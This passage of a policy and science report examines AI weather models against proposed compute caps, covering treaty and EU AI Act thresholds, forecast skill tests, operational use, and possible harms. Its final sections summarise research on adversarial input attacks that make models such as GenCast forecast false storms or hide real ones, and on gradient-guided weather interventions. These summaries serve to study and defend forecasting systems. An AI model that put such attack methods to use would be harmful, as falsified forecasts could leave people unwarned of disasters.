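The rules would affect smaller institutions more. The 64 A100s assumed for FourCastNet equal 20 H100s, which is over the chip limit, although the run used about 0.3 per cent of the compute at which monitoring starts. Scher and colleagues chose the two limits to match. Sixteen H100s, running at half their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

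Weather models run much further below the chips' peak speed. At the speeds that Yu and colleagues measured, sixteen H100s would take about 12 days to repeat Aurora's pretraining and 11 weeks to repeat GraphCast's. A university group that wanted to retrain GraphCast in a week would need around 170 H100s, ten times the chip limit, even though the training rules don't require approval for the run.

The rule also covers the machines that weather services use for numerical weather prediction. Article II lists "every supercomputer" among its examples of a covered cluster. According to the notes, coverage depends on whether the chips could train or run AI and on their combined speed. ECMWF's 30-petaflop machine in Bologna comes to about 30 H100-equivalents if all operations count equally, and to more if the rating refers to 64-bit numbers, as is usual for supercomputers. An AI forecast on a single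 chip would stay well below the limit.

Monitoring could be intrusive. Inspectors might install cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of the centre's declared work to verify it. The technical body could also limit how fast chips exchange data, to rule out training. This would slow forecasts from a physical model spread over many processors, which depends on these exchanges. If inspectors could not get enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, a serious problem for a daily forecasting service.

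Scher and colleagues also expect owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents to move them to larger facilities and use them remotely. Taken literally, this could apply to the Bologna machine.

Article VII lets inspectors use lighter methods where AI work is unlikely. The notes apply this to military and intelligence computers, and weather centres would have a similar claim. The exemptions in Article IV cover only training, so adding weather models to them would not change the rules on hardware. Countries that did not join would be worse off, because members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips.

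### The European Commission's weather example

The AI Act does not ban any training run for its size. It requires companies that put general-purpose models on the European market to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce the risks. The Act therefore affects a weather model only through the paperwork and testing it may require.

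The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission found it impractical to list those tasks. Its guidelines of July 2025 use a simpler, indicative test with two conditions:

training compute > 10²³ FLOP, **and** the model can generate language, or images or video from text

Language can be written or spoken, and computer code counts as text. The compute figure is typical of a model with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data.

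The type of output matters most. The Commission argues that a model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. The Commission also includes text-to-image and text-to-video models because they can produce many kinds of content, though it considers them narrower.

The guidelines then apply the test to a model "trained specifically for modelling weather patterns or physical systems" with 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which MIRI's ban begins. The model fails the test despite its size because it cannot generate language, or images or video from text. If it can do only a narrow set of tasks, that confirms the result. The presumption of systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP applies only to general-purpose models, so it would not cover a larger weather model either.

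One of the Commission's examples is a model that increases the resolution of images. The Commission treats it as meeting the test but excludes it because it can do nothing else. A weather model would be excluded for the same reason, even if someone classed it as an image generator on the grounds that a weather map is a kind of picture.

Under paragraph 20 of the guidelines, a model that meets the test is still not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. In exceptional cases, a model that fails the test is general-purpose because it can do many tasks.

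The Commission quotes a recital of the Act under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a lot of data by self-supervision (learning from the data themselves, without labels from people), should count as general. Aurora seems to fit, since it has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained this way, but it fails the Commission's test on both compute and output. Under paragraph 20, it could still count as general only if forecasting weather, pollution and waves amounted to a wide range of distinct tasks. It probably does not, because the Commission treats modelling physical systems as narrow.

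A model trained across many sciences would be harder to classify. A weather model that could also answer questions in writing would meet the test once its training passed 10²³ FLOP, and its developer would have to argue that it was nonetheless narrow.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission can amend or withdraw them at any time. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the consultation paper with the final text, predicted further changes as the technology developed. So far the test seems to have stayed the same. The European Commission's *General FAQ* still gave it in April 2026, adding that it is "not an absolute rule". A July 2026 update from another law firm, Mayer Brown (2026), dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, probably by mistake, since the Commission issued them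 on 18 July 2025.

### The models against the rules

The table uses the earlier estimates of training compute. The chip figures use the same working assumptions about hardware and count only the chips used for training, not others at the same site. The table includes AERIS because it is much closer to the ban than the five main models.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Total at peak chip speed (FLOP) | MIRI draft: training limits | Training chips in H100-equivalents (limit 16) | EU test for general-purpose models |
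|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ | No approval needed | 20 | Outside |
| GenCast | 10²⁰ to 3 × 10²¹ | 2.7 or 6.3 × 10²¹ | No approval needed | 6 or 15 | Outside |
| GraphCast | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 2.1 × 10²² | Approval needed only if inspectors go by chip time | 9 | Outside |
| Aurora | 6 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²² | Approval needed only if inspectors assume near-peak speed | 10 | Outside |
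| Pangu-Weather | 5 × 10²¹ to 3 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²³ | Depends on the estimate, and on whether its four networks count as one run | 24 | Outside |
| AERIS, 40 billion parameters | 6 × 10²³ (projected) | – | Approval needed | Over 10,000 | Outside |
| Hypothetical weather model | 10²⁵ | – | Ban, unless there is a carve-out | Far over 16 | Outside, if it can model only weather |

Miotti's treaty draft sets the same limit and would stop only the hypothetical model. California's SB 53 has a much higher threshold, defining a "frontier model" at 10²⁶ FLOP, including fine-tuning, according to a reader's comment under the MIRI post. A weather model would need more than 15,000 times Aurora's compute to reach that threshold.

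None of the five models needs an exemption from a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, whichever way inspectors count. Among the larger models already built, the 80-billion-parameter version of AERIS would need one if its developers gave it the full training schedule, and ORBIT would need one if trained for as long as in the example at the start of this section.

In the monitored band, developers would mainly need quick approval and an up-to-date list of permitted methods. Article IV already lets the technical body presume approval for a class of models it considers safe, and weather models would be a reasonable choice. Public forecasting centres and universities would benefit more from an exception to the chip rules, especially for supercomputers used mostly to solve the equations of the atmosphere.

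## Forecast tests and operational use: what the models deliver

An exemption is worth having only if AI weather models improve on forecasts from physics alone, and if bigger ones would improve on today's. Developers have tested their models heavily, and several forecasting centres now run them every day. In these tests, today's models beat physics-based forecasts on most measures. There is far less evidence about how much a bigger model would add, which is what a cap would affect.

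### How forecasters keep score

The most common score is the root-mean-square error (RMSE):

RMSE = √(average of (forecast − truth)²)

The average covers all grid points and many forecast dates, and a lower value is better. The formula squares each error, so one error of four degrees counts as much as sixteen errors of one degree.

Developers usually compare their models with two products of ECMWF's physical model. HRES is a single ten-day forecast on a 0.1-degree grid, which takes about an hour to run. ENS is an ensemble of about fifty forecasts from the same model.

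Nobody knows the true state of the atmosphere at every grid point, so the choice of reference data can bias a comparison of forecasts. Lam and colleagues scored GraphCast against ERA5, which it was trained to predict, and HRES against the starting states of later HRES forecasts, so that both models began with no error. Some ERA5 snapshots include observations made up to nine hours later, while HRES uses observations from no more than three hours ahead. To keep GraphCast from gaining an advantage from later observations, they started it only at 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. UTC, when ERA5 also includes only three hours of later observations.

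RMSE favours the blurred forecasts that training on squared error produces. Ensembles need a different score anyway, because they give a range of outcomes. The usual one is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = average of |xᵢ − y| − ½ × average of |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The x's are the ensemble members and y is the observed value. The formula takes the average miss and subtracts a credit for how far the members differ. Suppose four members predict 28, 30, 32 and 34 degrees, and the temperature reaches 34. The average miss is 3 and the credit is 1.25, so the score is 1.75. Four members that all predicted 31 would score 3. If the temperature reaches 31, the spread-out ensemble scores 0.75 and the unanimous one scores a perfect 0. Over many forecasts, an ensemble scores best when its spread matches its real uncertainty.

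### The headline tests

Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES on weather from 2018. They used 1,380 targets, covering 69 quantities, such as the temperature at a given height, at 20 lead times up to ten days. GraphCast had the lower RMSE on 90.3 per cent of them. For the geopotential at 500 hPa, which shows the large-scale pressure pattern, its error was 7 to 14 per cent smaller. Most of the targets on which it did worse were in the stratosphere, and without the two highest levels it was significantly better on 99.7 per cent of the rest. Lam and colleagues left out rainfall because ERA5's rainfall data are unreliable.

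GraphCast's developers also checked whether it won only because its forecasts were blurry. They fitted a blurring filter to each model's forecasts, tuned to minimise RMSE, and compared them again. GraphCast still won on 88 per cent of targets, so blur explains little of its advantage on this score.

*Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil* (2026), a later test by outside researchers, covers four regions in four months of 2024 and 2025. GraphCast beat HRES on temperature, humidity and geopotential almost throughout. The exception was a failure in one region, which a global average can hide. In southern Brazil in July 2024, GraphCast's skill score for geopotential five days ahead fell to 48, on a scale where 100 means parity with HRES.

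Lee (2026), in *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나*, a Korean review of forecast tests, reports that GenCast was better than ENS on 97.2 per cent of 1,320 targets in its developers' tests and took eight minutes to produce a 15-day forecast. Price and colleagues also tested GenCast with every member starting from the same ERA5 state instead of slightly different ones. This made the members too alike, but GenCast was still better on 97 per cent of targets by CRPS. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* reports a more realistic trial on 2023 weather, in which GenCast was fine-tuned on operational data and started from the analyses that forecasters had at the time. It was better than ENS on more than 96 per cent of targets.

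These percentages are less decisive than they seem. The 1,320 targets amount to far fewer independent tests, because the temperature at one height is closely related to the temperature at the next, and a five-day forecast to a five-and-a-half-day one. A win by 1 per cent also counts the same as a win by 20 per cent.

Bodnar and colleagues tested Aurora on three kinds of forecast besides ordinary weather:

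| Forecast | Compared with | Share of targets on which Aurora was better |
|---|---|---|
| Air pollution, 5 days | Physical models of atmospheric chemistry | 74% |
| Ocean waves, 10 days | Physical wave models | 86% |
| Tropical cyclone tracks, 5 days | Seven operational forecasting centres | 100% |

The pollution result is the weakest of the three but may matter most for saving compute, because the physical model with chemistry needs so much of it. According to *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry* (2026), Aurora produces a five-day global pollution forecast in under a minute. Each forecast starts from the Copernicus service's pollution fields, so the service still has to run its system.

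*FourCastNet 3* claims that its model is more accurate than the leading physical ensembles and about as accurate as the best diffusion models. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested the model on 178 tropical cyclones, along with GenCast and FGN, the method behind Google's WeatherNext 2. The two operational models in the comparison improved on ENS by a larger percentage near cyclones than globally. But their storms stayed about as strong as those in ERA5, whose grid is too coarse for the core of a hurricane, even though their developers had fine-tuned them on more detailed data.

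### In daily use

ECMWF has extended its AI system, AIFS, beyond ordinary weather forecasting. Lee reports that, by ECMWF's own account, AIFS was up to 20 per cent better than the physical model on cyclone tracks. A May 2026 upgrade added its first AI forecasts of ocean waves and snow cover, according to Qubit's *Jelentősen javul a középtávú időjárás-előrejelzés néhány új fejlesztésnek köszönhetően* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The same upgrade improved how the physical model handles heavy rain and sea ice, so ECMWF is still investing in both kinds of model. In October, ECMWF (2026) began publishing experimental ten-day AI forecasts of dust and reactive gases.

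In December 2025 the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) put three AI systems into operation. One produces a single forecast, another produces an ensemble, and the third combines the AI ensemble's 31 members with 31 from the physical model. In WVTF's *NOAA and the AI frontier* (2026), Jacob Carley of the National Weather Service says the 62 members together give a better idea of a forecast's uncertainty. He says the global physical model uses tens of thousands of processors for about two and a half hours per forecast, four times a day.

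NOAA's AI system makes a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes with 0.3 per cent of the computing resources, according to Jacobs, in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*. The agency expects it to extend useful forecasts by up to 18 to 24 hours. Daryl Kleist, deputy director of its modelling centre, cautions that the savings leave out the energy used in training. That omission is large. GraphCast took 32 chips four weeks to train and takes one chip under a minute to make a forecast:

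32 chips × 40,320 minutes ≈ 1.3 million chip-minutes

A service would have to run at least 1.3 million ten-day forecasts to use as much chip time as the training did. At fifty forecasts four times a day, that would take about 18 years. Training still takes little computing compared with running physical forecasts on a supercomputer every day, and many services can share one trained model, but the 0.3 per cent figure covers only running the model.

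Google replaced WeatherNext 2 with WeatherNext 3 in September 2026. The new version supplies forecasts to Search, Maps and the Gemini assistant, according to Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026). Its main practical advantage is more recent data, according to *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026). Traditional global models start from an analysis that is 6 to 12 hours old by the time anyone can use it. WeatherNext 3 also takes in satellite images about an hour old and makes a new forecast every hour. Insider.gr's *Google* reports that it was the most accurate system on a benchmark run by the start-up Brightband, ahead of other AI models and the physical models of ECMWF and the US weather service.

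### Two hurricane seasons

Hurricane forecasts are a good test because outsiders check them and developers can't tune a model to storms that haven't happened yet. Google's cyclone model made its first public forecasts in 2025. Jacobs (2025), in *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*, reports a preliminary count by Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami for 13 Atlantic storms. Five days ahead, the model's average position error was 165 nautical miles (about 305 km), compared with 360 (about 670 km) for the main US physical model. McNoldy left out ECMWF's physical model, which has historically been about as accurate as the official forecast, so the twofold gap overstates the gain over the best physical models.

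The official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center are a harder benchmark, because its staff weigh all the available models. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that Google's model beat the official track forecasts by as much as 30 per cent at five days in the 2026 season up to 6 September. On wind strength, the model only kept pace with the official forecasts, and a statistical blend of several models did best.

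Lowry also points out that average errors don't measure how much a model's forecasts change from one update to the next. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, Google's model had the smallest track errors, but its early forecasts changed far more than the official ones. The center's forecasters knowingly give up a little accuracy for consistency, because officials can't reverse an evacuation decision every six hours.

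### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to nearly 38 million farmers in 13 states, up to four weeks ahead, according to Sakshi Post's *AI-based weather forecasting*. Farmers who depend on rain can lose seed if they sow after an early shower and a dry spell follows. That year the monsoon arrived early and then stalled for 20 days, and the ministry says the forecasts correctly identified the pause.

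According to *India Just Proved A Better Way to Build AgriTech Solutions* (Vota, 2026), researchers chose the project's models by testing seven candidates on 60 monsoon seasons since 1965. The best two were ECMWF's AIFS and Google's NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with neural networks. The team blended them with a century of Indian rainfall records. Many AI weather models learn from ERA5 data from 1979 onwards, so the seasons before 1979 are probably the cleaner test.

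Vota also cites the economist Michael Kremer, who estimates that farmers gain more than $100 for every dollar the government spends. Kremer has a stake in the project, since he co-directs an initiative that worked on the programme, and Vota does not explain how he arrived at the figure. The ratio also leaves out what Google and ECMWF had already spent on training the models. It therefore reflects the value of getting an existing forecast to people who need it, not the value of a better forecast.

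India's weather service launched its own AI-enabled monsoon forecasting system in May 2026. It covers 3,196 blocks (subdivisions of districts) with a stated error of four days, according to Business Standard's *IMD launches two AI-enabled monsoon forecast models for first time in India* (2026). The service is also testing AI to sharpen rainfall forecasts for the state of Uttar Pradesh from a 12.5 km grid to a 1 km grid.

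### Storm strength and record-breaking weather

The models' most obvious failing in daily use is that they forecast storms as too weak. In the 2025 hurricane season, AIFS predicted storm tracks very well but underestimated intensity so badly that, Lowry writes, a forecaster would have done better with simple averages from past storms. In August 2026 ECMWF added a statistical correction, which cut the intensity error to a third of its previous size when its developers applied it to the 2025 storms. The correction works for the single forecast but not yet for the ensemble, which forecasters find more useful.

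Weather outside the historical record is a deeper worry. The equations in a physical model still apply when a record is broken, but a neural network has been trained on only a few decades of weather and may not extrapolate beyond it. In a worldwide test in 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that AI models underestimated how often heat, cold and wind records would be broken, and by how much. According to Lee, the physical model HRES consistently beat GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a Chinese model called FuXi.

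Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that this comparison was unfair because HRES forecasts one possible outcome, which is sometimes a record, while the AI models forecast an average of possible outcomes, which almost never is. Their own test compared ensembles with ensembles on temperatures over land in 2022. A record was any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour.

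| System | Improvement in CRPS over ENS, three days ahead | Improvement in forecasting records, three days ahead | Records hotter than every ensemble member |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | – | – | 39–45% |
| ENS with statistical correction | 14% | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast, operational version | 17% | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 24% | 9–17% |

The third column uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome (1 if the record was broken, 0 if it wasn't). The last column covers lead times up to five days. On this evidence, someone relying on the raw physical ensemble would have had no warning from any member for about four records in ten. Weather station measurements gave the same ranking. *Beyond the record* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and disputes the claim that AI models generally fail beyond historical extremes.

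The rebuttal is persuasive on heat, but it covers only one year and does not settle the question for wind. The corrected version of ENS predicted records nearly as well as the AI ensembles did, so much of the raw ensemble's weakness was a bias near the ground that takes little compute to remove.

Cyclones stronger than any in the training data would be a harder case for the models. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) examined such "gray swan" storms in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* cites their paper among the evaluations that exposed serious shortcomings on severe cyclones. No ensemble test on past weather can fully show how the models would handle these storms, since the record by definition contains none.

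### Dependence on physical models

Operational AI systems still rely on conventional data assimilation, according to ECMWF's *Building shared foundations for machine-learned weather prediction*, and Kleist attributes much of their skill to training on analysis data. Even WeatherNext 3, which also uses satellite images, takes two recent ECMWF analyses as input and was trained on ERA5 and HRES.

ECMWF is trying to remove the dependence. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype that learns only from observations and works through the latest 30 hours of them before each forecast. Two versions have been running every day, on grids of about 100 km and 30 km. They use only some of the available instruments, and the centre presents them as research. If the approach succeeds, weather services could forecast within minutes of new observations arriving. Until then, closing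 the physical models would eventually degrade the AI ones too. (The dependence on incoming observations also leaves room for deliberate manipulation, which is a separate problem.)

### What a cap would cost

A cap on training would leave existing models running and would not affect numerical weather prediction. Developers have to retrain their models because the data the models start from keep changing. ECMWF introduced a new version of its physical model in May 2026, and Google's team added several months of the new version's test output to WeatherNext 3's training data to prepare the network for the change. But a retraining run of the same size stays below 10²⁴ FLOP if the original did. A cap would therefore block the improvements that only larger runs could bring.

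The scaling law that Subramanian and colleagues fitted gives an optimistic figure. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP would reduce the squared error of a six-hour forecast by 39 per cent, and so the RMSE by about 22 per cent:

1 − √0.61 ≈ 0.22

That assumes the law still holds at thousands of times the compute at which ERA5 no longer supplied enough training data. Aurora's developers measured a much smaller gain, about 6 per cent for a model ten times as large. Ten times the compute is enough to train a model less than four times as large, so their result implies an improvement of only 3 or 4 per cent. Both figures describe short forecast steps or validation scores, and Kiefer and colleagues found that extra compute helps less as forecasts get longer. For comparison, GraphCast was 7 to 14 per cent better than HRES on the main pressure field, with about a thousandth of the compute that the cap would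 allow.

Google's own models provide a rough check on how much size helps. In the 2022 temperature test, WeatherNext 2's score was about 10 per cent better than that of GenCast's operational version (0.75 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 0.90). WeatherNext 2's network has 24 layers with a width of 768, compared with GenCast's 16 layers and 512. The number of weights in a transformer grows roughly with depth times the square of the width, so WeatherNext 2 is about 3.4 times as large. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* includes a version the same size as GenCast that was already 2.7 per cent better on average, so some of the gain came from the new method. The other 7 per cent or so is the combined effect of the larger network, four separately trained copies instead of one, shorter time steps and rollout training. The 10 and 2.7 per cent figures also come from different variables and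 years, so this is at best a hint that size contributed a few per cent.

WeatherNext 3 is larger again, by a factor of about 2.4, with 32 layers and a width of 1,024. Rasp and colleagues changed its data, resolution and training schedule at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the improvement in its scores came from size. Google's choice of a larger network suggests that it expects size to help when there are new kinds of data to learn from. If training WeatherNext 3 had taken a hundred times GenCast's estimated compute, the total would be between 10²² and 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which the MIRI draft would allow with approval.

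Many recent gains have come from changes that need less compute. ECMWF corrected its model's storm intensities after training. It has also built a model for forecasts up to six weeks ahead. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes this model as matching the physical ensemble from the second week to the sixth. The model uses a one-degree grid, with less than a tenth as many points as AIFS, and takes steps of 24 hours instead of six. AERIS's developers had cited stability at long range as a reason for their very large models, but this result suggests that a coarse model can also perform well at that range.

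No measurement yet of how much a cap would harm forecasting is good enough to settle whether weather models should be exempt. Such a measurement would require training a series of ensemble models that differ only in size and training compute, scoring them on forecasts of up to ten days and on extremes, and estimating what the improvement is worth to people who use forecasts. Most of these models would fit under the cap. At the speed Yu and colleagues measured for Aurora, a run of 10²³ FLOP would take about 75,000 H100-hours, less than a fifth of what their comparison of five models used.

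## Attack experiments and military uses: how the models could do harm

The case for an exemption rests partly on the idea that AI weather models can do little harm. Someone might use a model's forecasts for a hostile purpose, but the model adds little to what public forecasts and physical models already offer. Feeding a model false data to mislead the people who rely on it is a more serious problem, because researchers have shown that small changes to the input can make a model predict a storm that isn't coming or miss one that is. The chips and skills that go into training the models also have other uses.

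### Forecasts for armies and traders

Commanders have long wanted good forecasts. In June 1944 the Allies timed the Normandy landings by a forecast of a short break in bad weather. An AI model needs so little computing power to run that a unit with one chip could produce its own ensemble without a link to a supercomputer. This would matter most to countries that have no forecasting centre. But a country that lost access to ECMWF's starting data in a war would lose most of the benefit. That could change if ECMWF's experimental method of forecasting from observations alone succeeds, at least for countries with their own satellites.

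More accurate forecasts would help an army as they help everyone else. NOAA publishes its forecasts, so both sides in a conflict could read them. A military advantage would come from a private model that was clearly better than the public ones.

Armed forces are interested in AI for weather work, though there is little published evidence. The U.S. Air Force photo caption *Planes over water* (2026) describes a weather specialist briefing Air Combat Command leaders on an AI tool he developed to analyse weather data. The tool is part of a wider initiative by the command's new AI division. A tool that one specialist can develop takes far less compute than a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

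Weather also moves the prices of electricity, gas and crops, so traders pay for forecasts that are faster or more accurate than their rivals'. This is normally legal, and it tends to make prices reflect the coming weather sooner. An exempt model in private hands could increase large trading firms' advantage over small ones. That is a reason for competition authorities to take an interest, but a weak reason for a ban meant to prevent catastrophe. A trader who falsified the data behind other people's forecasts would do more damage.

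Forecasts also help predict how smoke, volcanic ash or radioactive material will spread. Emergency services usually feed forecast winds into a separate program that tracks the material. Someone who deliberately released a poison could use the same kind of forecast, but global AI models would be of little help. Most of the five main models work on grid cells about 28 km wide, wider than many cities, while national weather services publish finer regional forecasts from physical models. Aurora can forecast air pollution, but its developers trained it on only a few common pollutants. Obtaining a dangerous substance is also much harder than getting a wind forecast.

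### Weather modification

A more speculative use is to change the weather. In 2002 the American meteorologist Ross Hoffman suggested that small, carefully chosen disturbances might steer a chaotic atmosphere towards a better outcome. Researchers had to search for the right disturbance with physical models, which was slow. Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera used GenCast instead in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026).

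At each step but the last, as GenCast refined its random noise, Ueyama and colleagues pushed the emerging weather state slightly in the direction that would reduce rain in a chosen region twelve hours later:

adjusted state = GenCast's state − λ × (gradient of the later rainfall)

The gradient shows how the forecast rainfall responds to each number in the state, and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. The proposed intervention is the difference between the adjusted forecast and the ordinary one. It changes only temperature and wind, because the sea would quickly replace any moisture removed from the air above it.

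They tested this on all 219 cases of extreme rain in 2022 that met their threshold. Forecast rain in the target region fell by 31 per cent with the gentlest setting and 85 per cent with the strongest. Each case took about eight seconds to compute. Some of the rain moved to neighbouring regions, which the researchers consider physically reasonable. This shift also means an intervention to protect one country could flood another.

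These are changes to a forecast, and there are good reasons to doubt that the real atmosphere would respond the same way. When Ueyama and colleagues put the same disturbances into GraphCast, the forecast rain decreased in their Indian and Brazilian examples but only partly in a Japanese typhoon. They didn't test the disturbances in a physical model, and they warn that a disturbance out of balance with the surrounding air may quickly die away.

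*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. It reports that AI weather models of very different designs fail to reproduce the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of very small disturbances in the real atmosphere. Hoffman's idea depends on how small disturbances grow, so these models are a poor guide to which disturbances would work. The error probably matters less for rain twelve hours away than for a hurricane several days away.

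Someone would then have to carry out the intervention. Warming the lowest kilometre of air in one of the one-degree grid cells they used, near the equator, by one degree Celsius takes about

1.2 × 10¹⁰ m² × 1,000 m × 1.2 kg/m³ × 1,000 J/kg ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁶ joules

That is as much energy as more than 300 one-gigawatt power stations produce in twelve hours. Cloud seeding needs far less energy because it tries to trigger processes already under way in a cloud, but it can't impose an arbitrary pattern of wind and temperature. An AI model speeds up the calculation, but the main obstacle is moving or heating so much air.

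International law already covers hostile uses. Under the Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD), which opened for signature in 1977, members promise not to use environmental modification with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" as a weapon against one another. According to *The ENMOD Convention* (2026), a fact sheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the ban covers deliberately manipulating natural processes to produce phenomena such as hurricanes or changed weather patterns. Members also must not help others do this. *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists 78 member states.

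ENMOD restricts what states do to the environment, so training a model or calculating an intervention would not by itself break it. The convention's scope is debatable, and Jarose's *A Sleeping Giant?* reinterprets its definition of a modification technique to show how it could better protect the environment from intentional damage, especially in war. But even a broad reading would probably not cover the attack that researchers have studied most, falsifying weather data, because it changes a forecast, not the atmosphere.

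### False observations

Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, tested whether an attacker could make GenCast forecast extreme weather that wasn't coming. They assumed the attacker had a copy of the model and could slightly alter the starting state of a forecast, for instance by tampering with satellite data. With the copy, the attacker can use the model's gradients to find the small changes that affect the forecast most.

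They chose 100 populated places at random, ranging from mid-sized cities such as Leipzig to large ones such as Los Angeles, and a random date in 2022 for each. They altered the data from two days earlier and measured how much this changed the median of five GenCast forecasts on a one-degree grid. They counted weather as extreme if it departed from normal by as much as the top 1 per cent of yearly maximums.

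| Target | Added noise needed for a false extreme | Change in the forecast with 0.25% added noise | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | about 0.08% | +30.7 metres per second | 3.1% |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | +24.6 °C | 3.0% |
| Rain over 12 hours | under 0.05% | +221 mm | 0.2% |

The detection figures refer to the smallest attack that produced a false extreme. They come from a statistical test that assumes the defender knows exactly how much natural error the data contain. Real forecasters don't know this, so the test favours the defender.

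Imgrund and colleagues also hid real disasters. Their altered data removed the rain of Cyclone Amphan, which struck India and Bangladesh in 2020, from the forecast for the target area, and made the forecast for a 2006 European heat wave unnaturally mild. A third test moved Hurricane Katrina's predicted landfall away from New Orleans. Hiding a storm is probably the most dangerous form of the attack, because people who receive no warning don't evacuate.

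The paper describes these attacks as changing less than 0.1 per cent of the measurements, which is easy to misread. The experiments limited the size of the changes and allowed them at every point on the grid. The percentages seem to describe the increase in total noise, and independent errors add as squares, so an increase of 0.25 per cent requires a disturbance of

√(1.0025² − 1) ≈ 0.07

or 7 per cent of the normal error in the starting state. Ueyama and colleagues, who reran the attack for comparison, used a limit of 0.07, which fits this reading. The disturbance is still small, but the attacker has to place it precisely across the globe.

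The comparison with a single satellite is also an estimate. Imgrund and colleagues assumed that about a hundred satellites contribute roughly equally to the error in the starting state, then set their limit well below one satellite's share. They didn't pass falsified satellite readings through a data assimilation system, and an attacker would have to predict how that system would change the readings.

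Other groups have found the same weakness in other models. Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, attacked FourCastNet, again with full access to the model. They brought its 24-hour temperature forecast closer to a false target than to the real weather. They could also limit the input changes to temperature or to South America, and smooth them to make them harder to see. FourCastNet's developers had found that random noise in the input barely affected its average forecast, so resistance to random errors is little evidence of resistance to deliberate ones. Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025), in *FABLE*, steered forecasts towards a chosen result while keeping the altered inputs close to the originals. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025) describes a method for changing predicted cyclone tracks.

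The same techniques have legitimate uses. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models* (Froelich and Engelke, 2026) uses them to generate high-resolution tropical cyclones for research.

### How the attack would fare against a forecasting centre

Nobody has seen such an attack on an operational forecast. Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026), in *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, a white paper for an EU programme that ECMWF helps to run, say that such an attack would take substantial expertise and sustained effort. They also say that someone might want to try because forecasts affect commodity and energy prices, and climate projections affect insurance costs and property values. The systems that collect weather data are also vulnerable to ordinary hacking. Arif and colleagues cite an attack on NOAA in 2014 that compromised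 four websites and temporarily disrupted satellite images.

Imgrund and colleagues think governments are the most likely attackers, partly because they operate the satellites. A government could alter its own data before sharing them. But forecasting centres make new forecasts several times a day, so the attacker would have to keep altering the data until people acted on the false forecasts.

Withholding the model's weights would make the attack much harder, because an attacker would have to find the model's weaknesses by trial and error. If the model made a new forecast every twelve hours, 1,000 trials would take 500 days. But an attack designed for a public model can sometimes work on a different one. When Ueyama and colleagues applied the GenCast attack to GraphCast, it reduced the forecast rain in their Indian and Brazilian examples but not enough in the Japanese one.

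Physical models may offer a better defence. The attack on GenCast removed 95 per cent of the rain from the target regions, and in some cases none of it reappeared nearby, which suggests that the attack exploited flaws in the model. A disturbance with no physical basis may die away in a model that solves the equations of the atmosphere, so the physical forecast would still show the storm. Weather services that run both kinds of model, as NOAA does, would see that the forecasts disagreed. A National Weather Service spokesperson told CBS News that the new AI models were not meant to replace the traditional ones.

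Imgrund and colleagues don't consider this sufficient. They point out that a service that ran a physical model only to check AI forecasts of extreme weather would never check a forecast from which an attacker had removed the extreme. This objection doesn't apply to a service that always runs both models, as NOAA does, but their other objection does. A disagreement between the models doesn't prove tampering, and forecasters may trust the AI model because it has often been right before. If ECMWF succeeds in forecasting from observations alone and weather services later retire their physical models, they will lose this check. An attacker with a copy of a model that forecasts from observations alone could also calculate the changes to individual observations directly, without having to predict the effect of data assimilation.

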